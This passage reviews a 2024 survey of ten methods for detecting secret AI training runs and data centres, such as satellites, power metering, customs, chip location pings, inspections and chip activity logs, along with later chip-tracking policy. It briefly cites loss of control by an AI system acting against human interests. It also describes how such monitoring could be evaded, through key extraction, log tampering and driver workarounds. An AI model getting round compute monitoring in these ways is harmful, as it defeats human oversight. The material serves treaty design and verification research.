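# Wasil, Reed, Miller and Barnett's 2024 survey of ways to verify international AI agreements

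## What the survey asked and how it was put together

In arms control, verification means detecting whether a party to an agreement is breaking it. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have long relied on satellites, inspections and counts of declared equipment. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) considered how verification could work for artificial intelligence. They describe ten ways to catch a country that secretly trains a forbidden AI system or runs a forbidden data center, a site that houses large numbers of computer chips. For each method, they give precedents from other fields and an example of how a country might try to evade it. Akash Wasil was at Georgetown University, and he, Tom Reed and Jack William Miller held fellowships at the University of Cambridge. Peter Barnett worked independently.

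### Why countries would want to detect cheating first

Wasil and colleagues argue for a treaty because companies are racing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and countries caught up in that race may not have time to develop or test safeguards. One of their main concerns is loss of control, in which a powerful system whose objective fails to capture human values acts against human interests on its own. They also mention pervasive surveillance, autonomous weapons and misuse by malicious actors. They write that many experts think adequate safeguards may take years or decades of research. A treaty could slow the race to allow time for that research. Alternatively, countries could hand advanced development to a joint international project and outlaw it everywhere else.

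Wasil, Reed, Miller and Barnett present their survey as preparation for a future in which concern about AI is much stronger. They do not claim that governments are ready for verified international agreements on AI, and suggest that governments work on understanding the risks in the meantime.

Two rivals might both prefer a mutual limit to an unrestrained race. But if one stops and the other secretly continues, the one that stopped may end up worse off than if it had never signed. Each therefore has a reason to refuse the deal unless it can see what the other is doing. For this reason, the survey treats detection as a condition of agreement, saying that nations "might be much more likely" to accept rules that they can reliably check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise says that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the states involved can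 determine that others are complying. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, adds that it helps to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting systems can do.

These are arguments from theory and from the history of arms control, since no negotiation over a limit on AI training has tested them. The survey relies here on Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which reviews the record of three types of nuclear agreement. Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty could fall to levels that were managed successfully in nuclear arms control, but only with substantial preparation. Someone would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. Governments would also need to set up an initial,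 incomplete verification system with enough legal authority and precedent that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. If Baker is right, it would be a mistake to wait for a treaty before working on verification.

Verification differs from enforcement, which is the response after a violation is found. Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to future work. They say only that the response should be proportionate, so a small case of chip smuggling would call for a milder response than an illegal training run.

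Wasil et al. define a verification method narrowly, as something that could directly detect a breach, and they assume an adversary who is actively hiding one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a wider definition, under which a verification mechanism gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The difference matters to a country that has done nothing wrong and wants to show it, because a regime that is good at raising suspicion may be poor at dispelling it.

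### "Early and reliable" warning

By the survey's standard, a good method should give "early and reliable warning signs". A warning is early if it comes before the violator gains any meaningful unauthorized advantage in advanced AI, and the signs are reliable if a violation is very likely to be detected. The authors trace the idea to a 1946 US State Department report on the international control of atomic energy.

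The standard describes what a regime should achieve. Wasil and his coauthors don't say how many days count as "early" or what probability counts as "reliable", and they don't score the ten methods on either criterion. How much warning the standard requires in practice depends on how fast a violator could move, which varies with the violation.

### The two violations, and how to measure them

An *unauthorized training run* is the training of an AI system in breach of an agreement. The run might exceed a limit on computation, lack a required license, or use forbidden types of data or training algorithms. An *unauthorized data center* is a computing site that breaks agreed rules on size, number, location or form, for instance by exceeding a maximum computing capacity or a limit on how its chips connect. The two can occur separately. A country might build a secret site but never finish a forbidden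 run there, or it might carry out a forbidden run in a known data center.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two main technical reasons for limiting computation: advanced AI cannot do without it, and its large-scale use is detectable. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Total FLOP measures how much computation a training run used, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data center.

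The two violations are linked because a data center's speed multiplied by its running time gives the total number of operations. A data center that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10²⁵ operations. A site ten times as fast needs less than twelve days, so without a limit on data center size, the other parties could have only days to catch a forbidden run early. A limit makes any such run take longer and gives them more time to notice it.

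Wasil and colleagues quote a figure of about 10²⁵ FLOP for training the most powerful AI systems as of 2024. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10²⁶ was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. By September 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The newest figure, a New York Times count relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI Loops 101*, is nearly an octillion calculations (just under 10²⁷) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, close to a hundred times the survey's figure.

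The survey proposes no particular threshold, so this growth doesn't affect its list of methods. But it does change how many training runs inspectors would have to account for under a given threshold. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would have constrained no known model in 2024, whereas Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Both violations concern building AI. Wasil and colleagues don't cover how to detect forbidden *uses* of a finished system, such as putting it in charge of nuclear weapons or using it for AI research that could get out of control. They also don't cover how to check that a developer has run the safety tests a treaty requires.

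### How the authors compiled the list

The authors reviewed the literature on AI verification and governance, looked at how inspectors verify agreements in nuclear security, biosecurity and arms control, and held informal interviews with experts in technical AI governance. They say that the process was not systematic and that the result is not a comprehensive overview. The paper gives no search terms, number of experts interviewed or criteria for including a method. (A later report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), did set out criteria for inclusion.) The list therefore shows only that the authors found these ten methods plausible and could usually point to something similar in another field. A method's absence from the list is weak evidence against it.

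Wasil and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 28 August 2024 and revised it on 4 November. It then appeared as a poster on 15 December 2024 at the *Regulatable ML* workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. RegML's *Call for Papers* (2024) specifies double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, and describes the workshop as non-archival, meaning that accepted papers do not enter formal proceedings. The survey has therefore had some outside review, though probably less than a journal would require.

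### Three categories and ten methods

The survey sorts the methods by whose cooperation each one needs. *National technical means* are methods that a country can use alone, without the suspected country's consent. The phrase comes from the nuclear arms agreements of the 1970s, where it referred mainly to satellites and other sensors, but the survey also uses it for informants, customs records and bank reports. *Access-dependent methods* are inspections that the suspected country must allow. *Hardware-dependent methods* rely on agreed features built into AI chips or closely related equipment, so they need the cooperation of the companies and countries that make that hardware.

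In the survey's descriptions, the ten methods bear on the two violations as follows.

| Category | Method | Unauthorized training runs | Unauthorized data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | No direct use described | Yes |
| | Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| | Energy monitoring | Possibly, at known sites | Yes, if large |
| | Customs data analysis | No direct use described | Yes, through hardware imports |
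| | Financial intelligence | Indirectly, through funding | Indirectly, through hardware purchases |
| Access-dependent | Data center inspections | Yes, but probably only with chip activity logs | Yes, at sites open to inspectors |
| | Chip factory inspections | Indirectly, by checking for agreed chip features | Indirectly, by estimating chip output |
| | AI developer inspections | Yes | No direct use described |
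| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | No direct use described | Yes |
| | Chip-based reporting | Yes | Yes, where the rule limits how many chips connect |

A country working alone could learn a good deal about buildings, power and chip shipments, but whistleblowers are the only national technical means that offer a direct view of what a data center is training. The survey's categories overlap. An inspector who visits a data center can count the chips, but will probably need a chip activity log, a tamper-resistant record kept by the chip, to establish what those chips have computed. Inspection used this way is both access-dependent and hardware-dependent.

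The paper is inconsistent about how many methods it covers. The abstract and main text give ten, and the closing chart has ten rows, but the chart's caption gives twelve. That number matches an appendix table on the methods' limitations, which has twelve entries because it adds national intelligence services (spying by human agents and intercepting communications) and splits chip-based reporting into "fixed set reporting" and "firmware-based reporting". Firmware is the basic software stored on a device. The paper never defines fixed set reporting, though it seems to correspond to the main text's idea of a limit on how many chips may connect together. The caption and the appendix are most likely left over from an earlier draft.

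Adding intelligence services is the more important of the two changes. Espionage is an obvious way to learn about a secret program, and the main list has no entry for it. The appendix gives some reasons for caution. Spying infringes on sovereignty, and its sources are often classified, which makes it a poor basis for open discussion in an international forum because a government might be sure of a violation but unable to share its evidence.

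### Which methods are closest to ready

Wasil and colleagues also rank the ten methods by how much research each still needs, from little to significant. Whistleblowers come first, needing the least, because governments have used them before. Customs data is second because the United States already monitors semiconductor exports, and financial intelligence is third, again because of past use. Remote sensing is fourth because satellite imagery is already used to monitor what states and others do.

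Inspections of chip factories and of data centers come next. Wasil and colleagues think the expertise for these exists, but treaty designers would first have to decide what standards to require. Energy monitoring is seventh, even though it needs no one's permission, because researchers have done little to connect the existing technique to data centers and training. AI developer inspections are eighth, for the same reason as the other inspections. The last two are chip location tracking, which needs new hardware, and chip-based reporting, which needs new hardware, firmware and drivers (the programs an operating system uses to communicate with a chip).

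This ranking measures readiness, not effectiveness. "Has been used in the past" refers to use in other fields. The survey's precedent for whistleblowers is a US program that rewards people who report securities fraud, and its success is little evidence of whether an engineer in a closed state would report a secret data center. The four most ready methods are all national technical means, which the authors consider limited at identifying software-level violations and determined concealment.

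Data center inspections are probably ranked too high as a way to detect forbidden training runs, which is one of their two purposes. Experts may well know how to do the other, counting machines and checking them against a declaration. But if detecting a forbidden training run also requires chip activity logs, it will have to wait for some of the same hardware development that puts chip-based reporting last in the ranking.

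## Finding hidden data centers and tracking chips

Inspectors can visit only the data centers they know about. To find the others, a government has to detect heat, electricity use, hardware or money that the suspected country has not accounted for. Four of the survey's national technical means are ways to detect these traces. A fifth method would track the location of chips. It has advanced the most since 2024, because the United States wants it for a different purpose, stopping chip smuggling.

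### Remote sensing

A data center's chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building. Wasil and colleagues describe two kinds of evidence that satellites or aircraft could collect. Ordinary commercial satellite images show details less than a meter across, enough to pick out specialized cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment. Infrared images show heat directly, so they could expose a large site inside a building that looks like something else. An analyst could then estimate the site's power use from its cooling or heat, and use that to estimate roughly how many chips it holds.

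The survey gives two precedents for using satellite images. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares them with states' declarations of their nuclear activities and uses them to plan inspections. The Open Nuclear Network, a nongovernmental group, used commercial images to spot new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. In both cases the analysts had a good idea of where to look. Finding an undeclared site is harder, especially because, as the survey points out, a country could build underground, camouflage the building or conceal its cooling.

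Epoch AI now tracks large AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company announcements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from September, lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating site, with an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment. This work is good evidence that analysts can measure a known data center without entering it. It is much weaker evidence that they could find a secret one, because the owners of these sites publicize them and have little reason to disguise the cooling.

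### Energy monitoring

A government could also measure electricity use by obtaining grid data through espionage or by placing measuring devices on the grid. It would then estimate the number of chips from the power used, and FLOP from power over time.

Suppose that a site draws 10 megawatts and uses Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip when the survey appeared. Assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other overheads, which gives about 7,100 chips. Assume also that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that training achieves 40 percent of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, so the total is

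7,100 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second column below repeats the calculation for a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, assuming rounded values of 2 kilowatts and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at a 10-megawatt site | 7,100 | 5,000 |
| FLOP in 90 days | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 41 | 23 |
| Power needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 4.5 megawatts | 2.6 megawatts |

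A site with about 1 percent of the power of Colossus 2 could therefore break a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in a few weeks. With newer chips and a full 90 days, a site with less than 0.3 percent of that power would be enough. As chips improve, violators need smaller sites, so a fixed limit becomes harder to police from a distance each year.

A higher limit would be easier to police because the runs it prohibited would use more power. Under the Blackwell assumptions, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 26 megawatts, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest run in the first section, takes about 260. Treaty designers would have to weigh that advantage against the risk from the additional systems a higher limit would allow.

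Even a perfect meter reading would put only a rough ceiling on how much a site could have computed. Both sites in the table use 21.6 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, yet one performs almost twice as many operations as the other. The reading also wouldn't reveal what the site computed, because the same electricity could run a weather simulation or serve a finished model to millions of users.

Wasil and colleagues accept much of this. They call the method unproven in practice, expect detailed consumption data to be hard to get, and note that a violator could pass off a data center as some other heavy user of electricity. They think coarse measurements might catch only large violations. They cite a loose precedent, in which economists compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the official growth figures were too high. That comparison used national totals, in which a 10-megawatt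 site would be too small to notice.

### Customs data

Customs records might reveal hardware bound for an undeclared data center. Analysts would compare a country's imports of AI chips and other key components with what its declared sites could need, and look for a large surplus. The survey's precedent is Blue Lantern, a US State Department program that checks arms sales before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Blue Lantern investigates particular transactions, so it is a better precedent for following up a suspicion than for finding grounds for one in trade statistics.

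Chip smuggling into China is a more direct test. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have repeatedly got around the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in during 2024 and 2025, but doesn't name who made it. Feldgoise explains why any such number is uncertain. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have built statistical models of the total, but they have to guess how much smuggling remains undetected. The true total is twice the detected one if half of all smuggling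 is hidden, and ten times the detected one if 90 percent is.

The estimate of 450,000 chips could be far too high and still be worrying for a treaty, because the 7,100 chips in the example above are less than 2 percent of that number.

Trade records show part of this traffic. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs offices can classify the same goods differently, so a gap like this doesn't prove smuggling, but it helps investigators decide where to look. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit C4ADS, combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace three likely routes, through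 university purchases, transshipment in Southeast Asia and the companies behind one very large chip importer.

Both studies depended on records that China had kept. Importing the servers broke American rules but not Chinese ones, so Chinese officials had little reason to leave them out of the records. Under a treaty, the importing country would be the suspect, and could falsify the figures or stop publishing them. A discrepancy that emerges from two years of trade also can't give early warning of a run that takes 23 or 41 days, although it might reveal the stockpiling beforehand.

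Wasil and colleagues also point out that a country that makes its own chips may have few imports to count, and that a chip bound for a permitted site looks the same in customs records as one bound for a forbidden site. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion.

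### Financial intelligence

Banks could also flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and investigators could check them against customs records. As a precedent, the survey describes a suspicious activity report that a bank filed in the early 2010s under US rules against financial crime. The report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme, several arrests and the seizure of over $100 million.

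The payments for a forbidden training run should be large enough to notice. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* relays a Bloomberg report of a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is slightly more chips than the H100 site in the example holds. Such a purchase looks odd for a drug company but would look normal for a cloud company. The main weakness of financial monitoring that the survey identifies is that many purchases have legitimate uses. Bank secrecy laws and poor cooperation between countries also make it harder to use, and the survey warns that it may be disproportionately invasive.

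A payment for chips may reveal little about who will use them or where. Megaspeed is a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that it bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and that it may also have smuggled some chips into China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Because rented chips can stay outside the country that uses them, a treaty that counted only the chips on each country's soil would miss them.

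Financial intelligence is probably the weakest of these methods against a government. The bribery case involved private people whose bank was willing to report them, but a state that breaks a treaty can buy from its own suppliers through banks it controls.

### Chip location tracking

Wasil and colleagues propose giving each powerful AI chip a unique identifier and a secure tracking mechanism. They cite the IAEA's systems for tracking nuclear material and US rules for tracing packages of prescription drugs. They don't explain how to verify a chip's location, but refer to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which compares several approaches and favors measuring signal delays. This method is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify.

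The technique, ping-based location verification, starts with a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result, and the server measures the time *t* for the round trip. If *v* is the signal's speed, the signal can have traveled at most *vt*. It had to go out and come back, so the chip's distance *d* satisfies

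d ≤ vt / 2.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. A reply after 3 milliseconds places the chip within 300 kilometers. (A radio link is faster than fiber, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 kilometers per millisecond.)

Indirect cables, busy equipment or a deliberate delay can lengthen the round trip and make the chip seem farther away. Nothing can make it seem nearer, because the chip cannot sign the server's number before receiving it and no signal travels faster than light. For example, Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip over fiber takes at least 26 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen, but a reply that takes 40 could come from Shenzhen or from a nearby chip on a slow connection.

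A ping can confirm that a chip is where its owner claims, but it cannot locate a chip whose owner wants to hide it, because a chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply. If a registered chip stopped replying, the other parties to a treaty would have a reason to ask where it went. Older hardware that cannot reply to pings would need some other check.

The result is also reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. Someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key, and a quick reply would then no longer prove that the chip itself is nearby. This kind of tampering is a greater danger under a treaty than under export controls, because a government has more time, money and expertise than most smugglers. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified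 chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### Pings compared with inspections

The most thorough assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of method for checking a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

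The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections, would cost in each and how many diverted chips they would detect. As Feldgoise told Tavenner, inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET recommends a centralized ping system, with inspections to follow up its leads. Under this proposal, a trusted third party would run the servers, and a single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner.

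The result holds across 10 million scenarios, so it doesn't depend on a single guess about costs. But it comes from a model, and an error common to all the scenarios would not show up in the comparison. It also measures value for money in catching smugglers, and the parties to a treaty might be willing to pay far more per chip for an inspection because an inspector can see what else is in the building. CSET says that the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays CSET's figure for its precision, about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to distinguish neighboring data centers. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it.

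### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking requirement

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a way to detect diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have taken a different view in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled company representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing.

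Nvidia has also insisted that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders how a chip works. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises an objection that is harder to answer, arguing that a location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's local customers, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Better timing would not distinguish these cases. To do that, a treaty on training would need some record of the chip's work, such as a chip activity log.

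On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. It gave no start date and did not list the affected chip models. Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026), described the move as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled into China in two years. According to Voltgrid News, the software relies on signed reports from the chips, which only the two newest generations support. The arrangement also falls short of CSET's recommendation because customers, rather than an independent third party,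 do the verifying.

The Chip Security Act was close to passage but not yet law on 5 December 2026. Two days earlier, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Politico reported that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had backed a group of chip bills that lawmakers want in the annual defense package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, includes the act in that group and writes that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach it. The version a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It allows options other than pings, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that these audits need not be unannounced, so a customer could have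 time to prepare.

These measures are export controls, which a country uses to police where its own companies' products go. A treaty would need more. The act covers chips that leave the United States, so other countries would learn nothing from it about the many chips that stay there, and it does not cover chips that China designs and makes for itself. Its reports go to US officials, whom a rival government would have no reason to trust. If the act passes, it could still provide a large field trial of whether location checks work when people are trying to defeat them, which was not available for the 2024 survey.

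## Checking what known sites are doing

Pings can't show how many unregistered chips a declared data center holds or what any of its chips is computing. To find out, the other parties must send people inside or rely on records from the hardware. The survey first considers inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, then reports generated by the chips.

### Inspecting a data center

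Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors compare the unique identifiers of a site's chips with the declared inventory and confirm that every chip is an approved model. Inspectors would add up the chips' speeds to check that the site was within its FLOP/s limit. They would read the chip activity logs to check that the chips had run only licensed code for their declared purposes. They would also examine the records of large training runs and look for tampering.

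Inspectors can identify an oversized site just by counting its chips. If an agreement limits each site to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and each H100 provides 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a site may have up to 10,000 H100s. A site with 12,000 violates the agreement, whatever the chips are doing.

A chip inventory wouldn't reveal a forbidden training run, because it is the same whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. The operator's own records might help, but a country hiding a run would leave it out of them, so inspectors would probably need chip activity logs.

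Inspectors need not open every machine to look for tampering. If someone has altered a fraction *p* of the chips, a random sample of *n* chips will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the chips are altered, inspecting a sample of 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, even at a very large site. This assumes that inspectors recognize an altered chip when they examine it.

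The warning a visit gives depends on its timing. If inspectors visit every six months, the 41-day run from the earlier example could start and finish between visits. Logs would preserve the evidence, but inspectors might see it too late for early warning. Under continuous monitoring, inspectors stay at the site permanently. Scher and Thiergart describe a cheaper variant that could start immediately, in which inspectors count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that the largest data centers send auditors anonymized usage reports, and that the findings of any later inspections match those reports.

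A challenge inspection takes place at short notice when another party suspects a violation. It could catch a run in progress, but only if the suspicion arises in time and the host grants access promptly. Wasil et al. warn that because the host must agree to the inspection, it may have time to conceal a violation.

### Precedents from arms control

The survey's main precedent is New START, which allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year. Inspectors counted the reentry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads) on deployed missiles and the nuclear weapons on bombers, and confirmed that each side had converted or eliminated weapons as it reported. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. New START is good evidence that rivals can agree on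 detailed rules for counting each other's most sensitive hardware, but it also shows that verification that depends on access can end quickly.

Counting chips would resemble this work in some ways. New START gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, each side declared where they were, and inspectors checked samples of the declarations. But the treaty allowed each country only 1,550 deployed warheads, and a single 10-megawatt data center holds more than four times as many chips. Chips also get faster with each generation, so inspectors checking a limit on computing power would have to identify each chip's model as well as count the chips. The greatest difference is that a warhead counts toward the limit regardless of its intended use, whereas most chips in a declared data center would be there legally and a violation would depend on how someone used them.

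To detect tampering, the survey points to the seals that the IAEA puts on containers of nuclear material. Each seal has its own identifier and shows whether anyone has opened the container. Similar seals could go on server cabinets, but technicians regularly open these to replace failed parts, whereas nuclear material can sit untouched for years. Inspectors would have to supervise the repairs or pick out the few suspicious broken seals from the many broken during routine work.

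The precedent for challenge inspections is weaker. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand one through the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but the record shows only that countries will agree to such a rule, and perhaps that they hesitate to make the accusation it requires. The survey also cites on-site inspections under the nuclear test ban treaty, which could cover up to 1,000 square kilometers, but that treaty has not entered into force.

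The OPCW has made far more use of routine inspections. Inspectors tour a chemical plant, agree on a detailed plan, examine the site and review its records. Inspections are more intensive where the chemicals are more dangerous. An AI agreement could similarly focus inspections on the largest data centers and most advanced chip factories.

### Inspecting chip factories

If inspectors knew how many chips the world's factories produced, they could look for any that never reached a declared site. Few companies can make advanced chips, and the most advanced production depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on an international control list of nuclear-related goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

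Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors use a factory's floor area or its number of lithography machines to set an upper bound on its output. For machines, the calculation would be

maximum chips per year = machines × exposures per machine per year × chips per wafer ÷ exposures per wafer.

If a machine makes a million exposures a year, each wafer needs 20 exposures, and each wafer holds 60 large chips, the machine could produce up to 3 million chips a year. Inspectors could use this bound to detect a factory that declared far less equipment than it had, but not a small diversion. A 10-megawatt site needs about 120 wafers' worth of chips, which this one machine could process in less than a day. To catch a diversion that small, inspectors would need to follow individual wafers through the factory or monitor what leaves it. The second approach has a precedent in START I, an earlier treaty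 under which American inspectors kept a permanent watch on the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia.

Factory inspectors could also examine sample chips, perhaps partway through production, to confirm that they contain agreed features such as activity logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper whose authors are mostly at the research organization RAND, describes how technicians would strip a chip layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare it with the declared design. They would do this only for a random sample, because it destroys the chip and an advanced chip can have up to 100 layers. Secretly altering a design would also involve many people. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told the researchers that a change normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

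### Logs and alarms built into chips

The RAND paper also gives a detailed design for chip activity logs. It starts with secure boot, which lets a chip run only with approved system software, so its owner cannot simply replace the software that keeps the log. Before starting a job, the operator declares whether the job is training and where the model and data will sit in memory. The system software checks this declaration against what the chip does, then signs a certificate recording which code and data produced the result. The chip also keeps a running count of its certificates in storage that the owner cannot edit. If the count is 500 and the operator hands over 498, the inspector knows two are missing.

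Nobody has a complete method for recognizing a model and its training data when the operator is trying to disguise them. The chips' security features are also unreliable. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's versions during 2024. These features mostly protect customers against criminals, but under a treaty they would have to work even if a government, and perhaps the chip's designer, wanted the log to fail.

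In chip-based reporting, the last of the survey's ten methods, the chip or its networking equipment would send an alert when it detected a forbidden activity, without waiting for an inspector to read a log. Wasil and colleagues would put the detector in the firmware and drivers, which usually come from the chip maker. Developers write or choose most of the software above those layers, so they could more easily replace a detector in that software.

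Such a detector could check compliance with a limit on how many chips connect together. Training a large model requires groups of chips to keep exchanging updates. If a model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and an update takes two bytes for each, every group must send 2 terabytes each time it synchronizes with the others. The same group could answer users at 100,000 words a second while sending out less than a megabyte a second. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose slowing the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, which would make large training runs inefficient but leave ordinary use of finished models almost unaffected. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. The proposal's main weakness is that researchers are developing ways to train with less communication.

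The survey's precedent for chip-based reporting is Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate graphics cards from 2021, which detected when they were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards available for gamers. Within weeks of launching the first card, the company accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed, and that September Ethereum stopped using mining.

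This precedent counts against the method more than for it. Nvidia's cards slowed themselves down but sent no reports, so they are a precedent only for detection. They also used the layers that the survey recommends, and a private company defeated them in little more than a year. Nvidia could presumably build something stronger for a treaty, but governments would be trying to defeat it instead of cryptocurrency miners.

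### Monitoring chips already in use

Even if new chips reported perfectly, the millions of AI chips already in use would lack the agreed reporting features. The survey suggests retrofitting these older chips or phasing them out. Replacing them would be expensive. The RAND paper estimates that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Waiting for them to wear out would leave a gap in monitoring for several years.

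The RAND team's main alternative is to monitor the chips from outside. Both sides would inspect the monitoring devices, which could attach to existing equipment and come from a supplier that the inspectors trust. One kind, a network tap, copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers so that analysts can compare it with what the declared job should have produced. The other kind, an analog sensor such as a power meter, helps inspectors check whether declared jobs account for all of a site's computing.

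Take the earlier example of a site with 7,100 H100s. Over 90 days, meters show that all of them ran continuously, for a total of 15.3 million chip-hours. The developer declares a permitted training run of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors repeat random segments of it on computers that both sides trust, to confirm that it took place, and then estimate how much of the site's time it used:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (FLOP per chip-hour at full speed × efficiency).

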